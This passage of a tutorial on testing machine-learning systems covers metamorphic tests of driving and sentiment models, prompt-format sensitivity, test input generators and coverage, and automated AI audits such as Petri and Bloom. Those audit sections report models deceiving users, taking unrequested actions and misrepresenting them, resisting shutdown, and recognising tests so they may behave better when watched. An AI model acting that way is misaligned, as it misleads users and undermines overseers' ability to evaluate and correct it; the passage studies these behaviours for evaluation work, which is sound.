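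The tester runs both versions of each input under the same settings, several times each if the system's replies vary, and counts violations. The tester should also record how the violations are distributed across inputs. If 100 photographs of signs each appear in ten strengths of fog, 60 violations could mean that 60 signs failed once each, in the thickest fog, or that six signs failed at every strength. In the second case, the tester should investigate what it is about those six signs that causes the failures.

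### Choosing the severity

Almost any classifier can look good or bad depending on how strongly the inputs are modified, so testers use several strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich's image corruptions, the basis of the mean corruption error, come in five strengths. But averaging the results over the strengths loses most of the benefit of using several. Liao gives the example of a model that works well on images rotated by less than 10 degrees and fails beyond that. Its average score is poor, though it may be usable where cameras never tilt that far.

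Here are two invented road-sign classifiers with the same average accuracy:

| Visibility in added fog | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 94% | 86% |
| 150 m | 92% | 82% |
| 100 m | 89% | 77% |
| 75 m | 71% | 72% |
| 50 m | 38% | 67% |
| Average | 76.8% | 76.8% |

Within a carmaker's specification that covers visibility down to 100 metres, Classifier 1 is about ten points better, but Classifier 2 is safer if the car might keep relying on its classifier in thicker fog. The specification should therefore set the range of severities, and the tester should report the results for each step separately. One or two steps beyond the limit are also worth testing, to see whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly.

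The scale needs to correspond to real conditions. "Fog level 3" is only a software setting, so a tester who wants to make claims about 100 metres of visibility has to compare the artificial images with photographs taken in fog of that density.

### Driving scenes in rain and fog

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic testing to three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had finished second, third and sixth in a public competition. *DeepTest* shifted, scaled, skewed, rotated and blurred the images, changed their brightness and contrast, and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters. Many of the changes came in ten steps, such as rotations from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3.

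A car can take the same bend safely at slightly different steering angles, so requiring identical outputs would cause many false alarms. Tian and colleagues instead required the angle for the altered image, $\theta_t$, to stay reasonably close to the human label for the original, $\hat\theta$:

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_t)^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. This relation reuses the seeds' labels for the altered images, so only the seeds need to be labelled.

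The number of violations depends heavily on $\lambda$. In rain, the three networks together produced 6,133 violations at $\lambda=1$, 741 at $\lambda=5$ and 63 at $\lambda=10$. For Chauffeur, which had a mean squared error of 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, $\lambda=5$ allows an error of nearly 14 degrees. The tolerance also grows with the network's ordinary error, so less accurate networks get a looser test. A tolerance in degrees, based on what is safe on the road, would be easier to defend.

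Fog produced 4,448 violations at $\lambda=5$, and 4,112 of them came from Rambo. Rambo works from the differences between consecutive frames, so it may have reacted to how the artificial fog changed, or failed to change, from one frame to the next. The high count therefore may not mean that Rambo is especially bad in real fog.

Some of the changes altered the right answer. For example, the original steering angle may no longer be correct after an image is rotated 30 degrees. To exclude these cases, Tian and colleagues kept a simple change at a given strength only if the network's overall error stayed close to its error on the original images. This removes many invalid tests, but it may also remove the most informative ones. If moderate blur made a network steer badly on nearly every image, the filter would drop it as invalid. I'd rather have people judge whether a driver would steer differently.

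Tian and colleagues inspected the results by hand. They judged 130 of the 6,339 violations at their chosen settings, about 2%, to be false alarms, but acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. For the simple changes, such as shifts and blur, they judged 27 of 330, or 8%, to be false alarms.

### CheckList and the sentiment services

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned these ideas into CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing language systems. The tester starts by listing abilities that the task requires, such as coping with typing errors, names or negation, and then tries to write up to three types of test for each one:

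- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the output alone.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or to a known answer.
- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. It doesn't need a seed, and a template can produce many cases by filling slots such as "I didn't love the [food, flight, service]".

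They tried CheckList on services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate text as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the tests that modify inputs, they used unlabelled tweets about airlines. An invariance test counted as failed only if the predicted sentiment changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1, which stops tiny movements around a boundary from counting. These are some of the failure rates from November 2019:

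| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add random links and user names | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a positive phrase; the score must not fall | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a negative phrase; the score must not rise | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

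Google's service rated about a third of the tweets as noticeably more positive after the testers added an insult. The test needed no labels. The rates may not be typical, because Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, and the services have had years to change since.

They also tested whether CheckList helps people find problems. The team behind Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for things like negation and emojis, spent about five hours with it. They thought of roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20 with help, and found many bugs they hadn't known about. The study had no comparison group, so the team may have found some of these bugs simply because they spent five hours looking.

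In the second study, eighteen people with experience in language processing each had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. One group worked unaided as a comparison, one received the list of abilities, and one received both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
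| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list. Participants who also had the templates created about 40 times as many cases per test but found few extra bugs, and with six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 bugs could easily be chance. The participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study is evidence for thinking systematically about what to test, not for modifying inputs in particular.

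### A change that alters the right answer

Some harmless-looking typing errors and rewordings change the correct reply. Suppose the shoe shop, which accepts returns within 30 days, starts from the question "I bought these boots 35 days ago. Can I return them?" The assistant correctly replies no. The tester expects the same decision for four altered versions of the question.

| Altered question | Correct reply | Assistant's reply |
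|---|---|---|
| I bought these boots 35 days ago. Can I retrun them? | No | No |
| I bought these boots five weeks ago. Can I return them? | No | Yes |
| I bought these boots about a month ago. Can I return them? | Ask for the date | Asks for the date |
| I bought these boots 25 days ago. Can I return them? | Yes | Yes |

When the replies are compared automatically with the original "no", three of the four versions count as violations, but only the "five weeks" reply is a failure. "About a month" is a natural paraphrase of 35 days, but it leaves open whether the customer is inside the limit. The 25 came from a program that makes typing errors by replacing a character with one near it on the keyboard, and this change turned a late return into a valid one.

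The mistake can also hide a failure. If the assistant had answered "no" to the 25-day question, the comparison would have recorded a pass, even though the shop's policy allows the return. A tester can reduce this risk by excluding numbers, dates and words like "not" from random edits, then testing changes to them separately, each with its own correct answer.

### Formatting and reordering prompts

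Language models allowed new kinds of changes to inputs, because the same question can be formatted in many ways. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the spaces and punctuation around them, and the way a prompt numbers its options. They kept the wording of the labels and the worked examples fixed, so that only the formatting could explain a difference in results.

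One study ran models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread in performance between the best and worst prompt formats. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B, one of Meta's models, the spread reached 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested with a larger pool of 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are dated, but they show how much an unreported choice of format can change a result.

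Formatting could change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points in a different format. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A significance test on one format can't detect such a reversal, because adding questions in that format only makes the same result more certain. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so there was no neutral format for comparisons.

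Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question is a similar change, but if the correct option moves from B to D, the letter of the answer should change while its text stays the same. An option such as "all of the above" can't move to the top without changing its meaning. The comparison is simpler when a model judges whether two questions are duplicates, because swapping them should not change the answer. However, two research models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, BERT and RoBERTa, changed 4.4% and 2.2% of their answers when the questions were swapped.

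### Changing the numbers

Rewording a problem should not change its answer, but changing its numbers usually does, so the tester needs a formula for the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote such formulas for 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level questions. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with variables and set conditions that keep the problem sensible. For instance, a total to be shared among children might have to divide evenly. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions.

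They checked that the original numbers still produced the original answer, read ten random versions of each problem, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. The last check is useful and takes little effort, but it would miss a faulty question if two models happened to give the expected answer.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88% on the 100 original problems to an average of 82.1%, and its scores on its best and worst sets of new versions differed by about 15 points. Changing only names had less effect than changing numbers. The strongest models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o, for example, went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also took the results as evidence that language models match patterns from their training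 data instead of reasoning.

The variation between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. If names and numbers never affected whether Phi-3.5-mini solved a problem, all 50 scores would be identical, so these details clearly mattered. But if a model had an 82% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points by chance alone. Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and with that much variation, a 15-point gap between the best and worst of 50 sets is about what we would expect.

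The size of the drop is also in dispute. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact. A 2025 tutorial, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), used their paper as a case study and argued for a test that allows for error in both scores. Under that test, Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points has a standard error of about 3.3, so the drop is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but they don't think extensive testing would add much to their main point.

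Neither test is ideal, because the new versions come from the same 100 problems as the originals. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* uses a better method, a mixed model, on 20 open-weight models (anyone can download their weights). The reported drops were often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the data set, though the analysis also found some specific ways in which models fail. These results undermine the general claim about reasoning more than the method of changing numbers.

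The paper's other main result is harder to attribute to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added clause says that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, another OpenAI model.

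Some of these clauses are ambiguous. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't change the prices, but a reader might reasonably assume that it matters. The kiwi question doesn't have this ambiguity. A tester using irrelevant clauses should first give the altered questions to a few people, and discard any for which a careful reader also gives an answer that would be marked wrong.

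More recent work gives less reason to search for a single damaging format. In 2026, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested open-weight models on 24 versions of each question and found that individual settings, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had only a minor effect on overall performance. They concluded that the changes act more or less like arbitrary noise. In an existing benchmark of questions about tables, no type of change was consistently the hardest either. Sclar and colleagues likewise found that no format was good or bad for every model. A shop testing its assistant would probably learn more from a varied batch of rewordings than from an exhaustive study of punctuation.

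### Consistent errors and combined changes

A relation that requires the same output misses consistent errors like those the sentiment services made. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed every case and Google's failed 90.4%. An invariance test that replaced "plane" with "pilot" would have found almost none of these errors, because the services would have been wrong both times. Ribeiro and colleagues found the problem because their minimum functionality tests specified the correct answers.

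Ordinary labelled tests can miss such errors too. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of film-review sentences containing a negation but failed on 84.8% of simple sentences ending with one. The tester therefore needs some labelled cases aimed at each ability, even if altered inputs make up most of the test. Relations that require the output to change also help. In the question-matching task, changing a person's name in only one of two duplicate questions should mean they are no longer duplicates, but both research models missed this in at least 30% of cases.

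Testing changes one at a time doesn't show how they will affect a system in combination. A classifier may read a sign through fog or blur alone but fail when both are present, because the fog lowers the contrast and the blur softens what is left. Changes can also cancel out, as when one darkens a photograph and the next brightens it.

In one experiment, Tian and colleagues made 70,000 altered images by applying seven types of change, at ten settings each, to 1,000 images. Combining every pair of changes at every pair of settings would have made 2.1 million. They instead chose combinations with a search guided by neuron coverage, which produced 820 violations at $\lambda=5$. They judged 46 of these (5.6%) to be false alarms, compared with less than 1% for fog alone. Two changes that each preserve the right answer may not preserve it together, so the tester has to check the combined images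 again.

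## Generating new inputs

Tools that make small changes to existing images may leave much of the domain untested, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. Testers therefore also create inputs from scratch, or change existing ones so freely that little of the original remains. These inputs come without reliable labels, so the tester needs another source for the right answer. The tester also has to check that a right answer exists, because a generated picture may show nothing recognizable.

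### Templates and random sampling

The simplest method is to describe the domain and draw from it at random. The tester lists what can vary, writes a template like CheckList's, lets a program fill it in, and runs the system on the results. Suppose the shoe shop takes back only unworn shoes, within 30 days. The tester could generate 360 questions from the template "I bought these [boots, trainers, sandals] [1 to 60] days ago and [have, haven't] worn them outside. Can I return them?"

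The test oracle is a short program that applies the returns policy to the values in the slots. It is reliable because the tester knows what went into each question. But the right answer is "no" for 270 of the 360 questions, so an assistant that always answers "no" would score 75%. The tester should report separate scores for the "yes" and "no" questions.

Templates take little effort, but the questions sound alike, and few customers write like that. Random sampling is also slow to find narrow failures. If the assistant wrongly accepts unworn shoes on day 31 and makes no other mistakes, a random sample of 50 of these questions would miss it nearly two-thirds of the time. It makes sense to add questions about the days around the limit by hand.

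### Simulators

A driving simulator calculates what a car's cameras would record and how the car would move. The tester chooses a road, the weather and the traffic. The simulator draws the first camera image, the system under test returns a steering angle, and the simulator moves the car and draws the next image. This continues until the car finishes the route or breaks a rule.

The simulator places every sign, so it can supply the right label for each one. For driving, the oracle is a set of rules, such as staying in the lane. The rules apply to the consequences of the system's outputs, so a small steering error that the car soon corrects doesn't count as a failure. Tian and colleagues' tests used single camera images, so they could not distinguish such errors from failures.

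Somebody has to build the simulated roads and signs, and each simulated drive takes computing time. Some failures will also come from the simulator, for example because its wet asphalt reflects light differently from real asphalt. The carmaker should repeat a sample of the failures on a test track before attributing them to the system. For an agent that issues refunds, the equivalent of the simulator is a copy of the shop's accounts with invented customers, and the oracle checks the balances afterwards.

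### Searching near the decision boundary

In random sampling, most runs test inputs that the system handles easily. A search-based generator uses the system's responses to choose which inputs to try next.

DeepJanus, one of the tools in Riccio and Tonella's study, looks for pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other wrongly. For handwritten digits, it starts from an image of a digit, such as a 5, and converts it into a line drawing defined by a few control points. It makes pairs of variants by moving the points slightly, turns them back into ordinary images and runs the classifier on both. It keeps the pairs that are closest to changing the classifier's answer, resemble each other most and differ from the pairs it already has. It alters these pairs and repeats the process.

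The resulting pairs show where the classifier's behaviour changes. The classifier has a problem if the misread digits look like normal handwriting, but probably not if they look like scribbles. The tool uses the label of the original 5 as the oracle, assuming it still applies. The main drawback is that the method requires a drawing model. Riccio and Tonella could use one for digits but found no effective equivalent for complex photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of that part of their study.

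DeepHyperion, a 2021 tool, maps where a classifier fails. The tester picks features, such as how slanted and how bold a digit is, and divides each into ranges to form a grid. The program generates a digit, measures its features and puts it in the matching cell. If the cell is occupied, the program keeps whichever digit brings the classifier closer to an error, or further into one. It then alters a digit from the grid and repeats the process with the result.

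A map like this could show that the errors cluster among bold, strongly slanted digits, which is much more useful to a developer than an unsorted list of failures. The oracle is again the original label. Each cell shows the worst digit found rather than a typical one. A cell may be empty because no such digits exist or because the search did not reach them.

### Generative models

With a drawing model, somebody has to work out what digits consist of, but a generative model learns this from examples. A variational autoencoder, for instance, is a pair of neural networks. The first compresses each training image into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from that list. Changing the numbers and running the second network produces a new image.

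SinVAD, a test generator, adds a random value to one of these numbers, rebuilds the image, runs the classifier on it and continues from the versions that bring the classifier closer to an error. Another tool, Feature Perturbations, changes the first layers of the image-producing network, which control high-level features. Both can produce realistic images that are quite unlike any in the collection. Both also use the starting image's label as the oracle, which is riskier here than with fog because a small change in the list of numbers can turn a 5 into a 6, and the test would then mark the correct answer "6" as an error.

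### The 2025 comparison of four generators

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares SinVAD with three other tools. DeepHunter repeatedly changes an image's pixels, brightness and geometry, guided by coverage. DeepFault identifies the units in a network that seem most involved in its errors, then alters pixels to activate them. AdvGAN is a network trained to produce a misleading alteration in a single step.

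The experiment used three classifiers of increasing complexity. The first classified small grey images of handwritten digits from MNIST, the second classified photographs from CIFAR-10, and the third classified photographs from ImageNet. For each classifier, the test inputs were 1,000 images it had classified correctly, split into ten sets of 100, and every tool ran on each set.

They measured fault finding in two ways: the share of original images for which a tool produced at least one misclassified version, and the share of all generated images that the classifier got wrong. They measured naturalness with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a neural network. Lower values mean the new image is closer to the original. They measured diversity by the standard deviation of the size of the changes.

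| Tool and images | Originals with a failure | Generated images misclassified | LPIPS | Variation in size of change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter, MNIST | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| DeepHunter, CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46 |
| DeepHunter, ImageNet | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault, MNIST | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| DeepFault, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
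| DeepFault, ImageNet | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 743 |
| AdvGAN, MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 16 |
| AdvGAN, CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25 |
| AdvGAN, ImageNet | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60 |
| SinVAD, MNIST | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 1.45 | 58 |
| SinVAD, CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87 |
| SinVAD, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 0 | 540 |

No tool was best in every case, and results on simple images predicted results on complex ones poorly. DeepFault found failures for 1% of the digits but 90% of the CIFAR-10 images. DeepHunter took about two seconds per digit and 18 minutes per ImageNet photograph, so processing 1,000 photographs one after another would take 300 hours.

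Ranking tools by fault finding alone can reward invalid inputs. On ImageNet, it put SinVAD first with a perfect score. Mzoughi and colleagues explain that SinVAD's generative model couldn't handle large photographs and produced invalid images, such as plain black ones. The classifier "failed" on all of them because no answer could have been right.

The other measures also have weaknesses. LPIPS compares a generated image with its original, so it penalizes a realistic image that looks different. The diversity measure would give a low score to a hundred changes of different kinds if they were all the same size. No human checked whether a misread digit still showed the original number.

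### Are the generated images valid?

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge whether inputs were valid. They call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic. For example, a heavily edited photograph of a dog can look very odd and still be recognizable as a dog.

One study tested five generators on MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each set of digits, starting from images of a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, starting from images of pizza. The researchers then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and asked two of them what each image showed. They discarded an image if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid.

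The table gives the share of images that people judged valid and, in brackets, the share of those valid images that still showed the original class:

| Tool | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (alters pixels) | 81% (92%) | 77% (79%) | 90% (94%) |
| DLFuzz (alters pixels) | 100% (99%) | 96% (50%) | 100% (95%) |
| SinVAD (generative model) | 100% (58%) | 90% (9%) | 60% (83%) |
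| Feature Perturbations (generative model) | 99% (54%) | 81% (46%) | 100% (100%) |
| DeepJanus (drawing model) | 100% (93%) | 61% (9%) | not tested |

Most images were valid, but many no longer matched their expected labels. This was clearest in SinVAD's house numbers, where people recognized a digit in 90% of the images, but only 9% of those digits were still a 5. People confirmed at most about six of the 100 failures that SinVAD reported there. In the rest, the classifier may well have classified the new digit correctly. SinVAD's 89% on MNIST in the 2025 comparison probably includes such cases too.

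Checking thousands of images by hand takes a lot of work, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each trains an autoencoder on the classifier's own training images. The autoencoder is bad at rebuilding images unlike its training images, so the check rejects any image that the autoencoder rebuilds too badly. On average, the checks agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

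That description is too generous because people accepted most of the images. A rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. SelfOracle rejected 136 of the images on which both people agreed, and they had judged 107 of those valid. Many were digits on a background that wasn't completely black, which is unusual in MNIST but doesn't make the digits hard for people to read. On ImageNet, both checks accepted everything, including SinVAD images that people saw as meaningless patchwork. These checks detect images that are unlike the training data, but robustness tests often need such images.

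No one seems to have directly replicated the study, but later work on related questions is consistent with its findings. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a check that combines several image measures and learns how to weight them from a person's judgements. The paper reports that this check performs significantly better than those that use a single measure, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

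*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tries to make better images in the first place, by pulling the generative model's latent values towards their average. On MNIST, people judged 44% of test cases valid without this adjustment (11 of 25) and 80% at the best setting. With only two assessors, the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large. A survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), finds that other studies check validity either by calculating how similar new inputs are to their seeds or by asking people to judge them. I'd trust the calculations only after comparing them with people's judgements on the system being tested.

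### Language models that write test cases

Language models can produce more varied questions than templates, but they also write poor ones. AdaTest, which Marco Ribeiro (the lead author of the CheckList study) and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, relies on a person to filter them. The tester names a topic and supplies a few example tests. A language model writes more tests in the same style, and the software runs them on the system under test and lists the most likely failures first. The tester keeps, corrects or discards them, and those kept become examples for the next round.

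The shoe shop's tester might start with "The box got wet. Can I still return the shoes?" The language model could suggest variants in which the customer threw the box away or used it to post something else. If the assistant refuses one of these returns although the policy doesn't mention boxes, the tester keeps that question and explores packaging further in the next round.

The person acts as the test oracle, deciding the right answer and whether the question makes sense. This guards against invalid inputs from the start, but every test kept takes someone's time. The process also tends to produce tests similar to early successes, so the shop could end up with 200 questions about boxes and none about exchanges.

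### Petri

Automated auditing tools also hand the conversation and the grading to language models. They look for behaviour such as deceiving a user, which may only emerge over a long exchange. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation and what to look for. For the shop, it could describe an upset customer with late boots and an assistant that can issue refunds.
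2. An auditor model sets the scene by writing the target model's instructions and inventing its tools.
3. The auditor plays the customer and makes up the results of any tool the target uses. It adapts to the target's replies and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach.
4. A judge model picks out the important passages, summarizes the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.
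5. The person reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instruction.

The judge is the test oracle, and its verdicts vary. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated models from OpenAI, its own developer, as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic recommends that people read a sample of conversations themselves and use Petri to find leads, not as a benchmark.

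Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) contains the most recent broad comparison. Two auditors each ran 181 seed instructions, producing 362 conversations per target model, and three judges scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic designed the test and its own model shared first place, but it used judges from three companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

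### Whether the audits look real

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use, and Petri's early conversations contained many clues that they were tests. Anthropic found that the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the auditor's messages as in people's messages in ordinary chats with AI systems. Some messages also carried dates that a newer model could recognize as past.

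The January version added more detailed seed instructions and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes roughly halved how often Claude models said they were being tested. The models may still have noticed without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about that.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Petri's third version came out at the same time. According to Anthropic, it has an add-on called Dish that runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

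*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested Dish on audits that re-create ordinary, harmless tasks. A judge saw each audit with the matching real conversation and had to say which was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. Dish lowered the rate at which the judge picked the audit from 15% to 10% with one auditor model, but raised it from 9% to 16% with another. The average with Dish was 13.6%. In a direct comparison with plain Petri, the judge picked Dish as the real one 59% of the time. Dish therefore looked somewhat more realistic than Petri, but the judge could still tell both from real use quite easily.

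An auditor can also continue a real session, as in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). Its comparison set has 30 real sessions, including ten in which the model misbehaves, so that a judge can't identify the audit by misbehaviour alone. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) cautions that, even with such improvements, the behaviour an auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives.

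### Bloom

Petri looks for any worrying behaviour, whereas Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A language model first analyses the tester's description of the behaviour and any example conversations. It then writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Next, it runs each scenario with the target, simulating both the user and the tools. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

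Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of several judge models with human scores on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a correlation of 0.86, though with so few conversations the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.92. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which probably helped Opus 4.1. In a second check, they instructed models to behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the unmodified models. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the unmodified model did so about as often.

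They then tested 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran three sets of 100 conversations per model for each behaviour, and how often each behaviour appeared was generally stable across sets.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. When Gupta and colleagues studied how much four Claude models favour themselves as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three depended on how much reasoning the evaluating model did. The choice of model to act out the scenarios also mattered. When GPT-5 acted them out for one of the odd behaviours, growing steadily more enthusiastic, the gap between the modified and unmodified models was one point, compared with about six for the others. An elicitation rate therefore means little without the settings that produced it, and Gupta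 and colleagues ask users always to report the two together.

Bloom is less suitable for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as whether a program works. The shoe shop could use it to see how often the assistant gives in to upset customers, but the template and its short policy program would be a better oracle for the refund decision itself.

### Many failures or realistic ones

Generators that cause more failures often produce less realistic inputs. In the 2025 comparison, this was broadly true on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the tools with the highest failure rates made the least natural images. On MNIST, however, AdvGAN caused the most failures and its images also stayed closest to the originals.

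When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios for auditing language models more realistic, several models took fewer unrequested actions. The conversations suggest that the drop came from some models missing the opportunities to misbehave, which now appeared later and among ordinary material, rather than from an improvement in the models. Real opportunities may be just as easy to miss, so the lower figure could be closer to actual behaviour, but it leaves the tester with fewer examples to study.

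The kind of failure to look for depends on the threat. An attacker doesn't care whether an image looks natural, and Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-altering tools more relevant to security than to ordinary use. A carmaker worried about weather should first decide what counts as a plausible road scene, then search as thoroughly as it can within those limits. Failures outside those limits may still reveal something about the classifier, but the carmaker should list them separately.

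### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Generated failures, like those found by a gradient search, don't give a failure rate, even if all of them are valid and realistic. Suppose the shoe shop is comparing two assistants, and 1% of its customers' questions are about gifts. A search that concentrates on likely failures generates 900 questions about gifts and 100 about everything else.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
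|---|---|---|
| Error rate on gift questions | 40% | 20% |
| Error rate on other questions | 1% | 2% |
| Failures in 1,000 generated questions | 361 | 182 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 real questions | about 14 | about 22 |

The generated test suggests that Assistant A fails on 36% of questions, when the true figure is 1.4%. It also makes Assistant B look twice as good, although B would give more customers a wrong answer. The test is still useful, because it shows that both assistants have trouble with questions about gifts.

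Failure rates can differ widely even within one experiment, depending on what is counted. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of the original images, but only 6% of the images it generated caused a failure. Neither figure is the classifier's error rate in actual use. Anthropic similarly says that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could bring out a given behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, says it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the settings tested.

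To estimate a real failure rate, the shop needs to know how common each kind of question is. It can then draw questions of each kind at random, measure the error rates, and weight each rate by how often customers ask that kind of question. For Assistant A, that gives 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.4%. The shop has to draw the questions from those real customers ask, or from something very close to them.

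## Monitoring test coverage

A tester can generate thousands of road-sign images without noticing that none of them shows a sign at night. Measuring test coverage helps to prevent this. The tester lists what the tests should exercise, such as lines of code, neurons or driving conditions, and calculates the share that at least one test has reached. The most useful result is the list of items that no test has reached, because the tests cannot have revealed any mistakes in them. Even a line of code that has run may still be wrong for some other input.

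Programmers rely on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard that requires tests to run every statement of the most critical software. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because nearly every input runs the same code. In most of the systems tested in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. *DeepXplore* proposed counting activated neurons instead.

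### Neuron coverage

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's neurons $N$ whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\big|}{|N|}.$$

Here is an invented road-sign classifier with four neurons:

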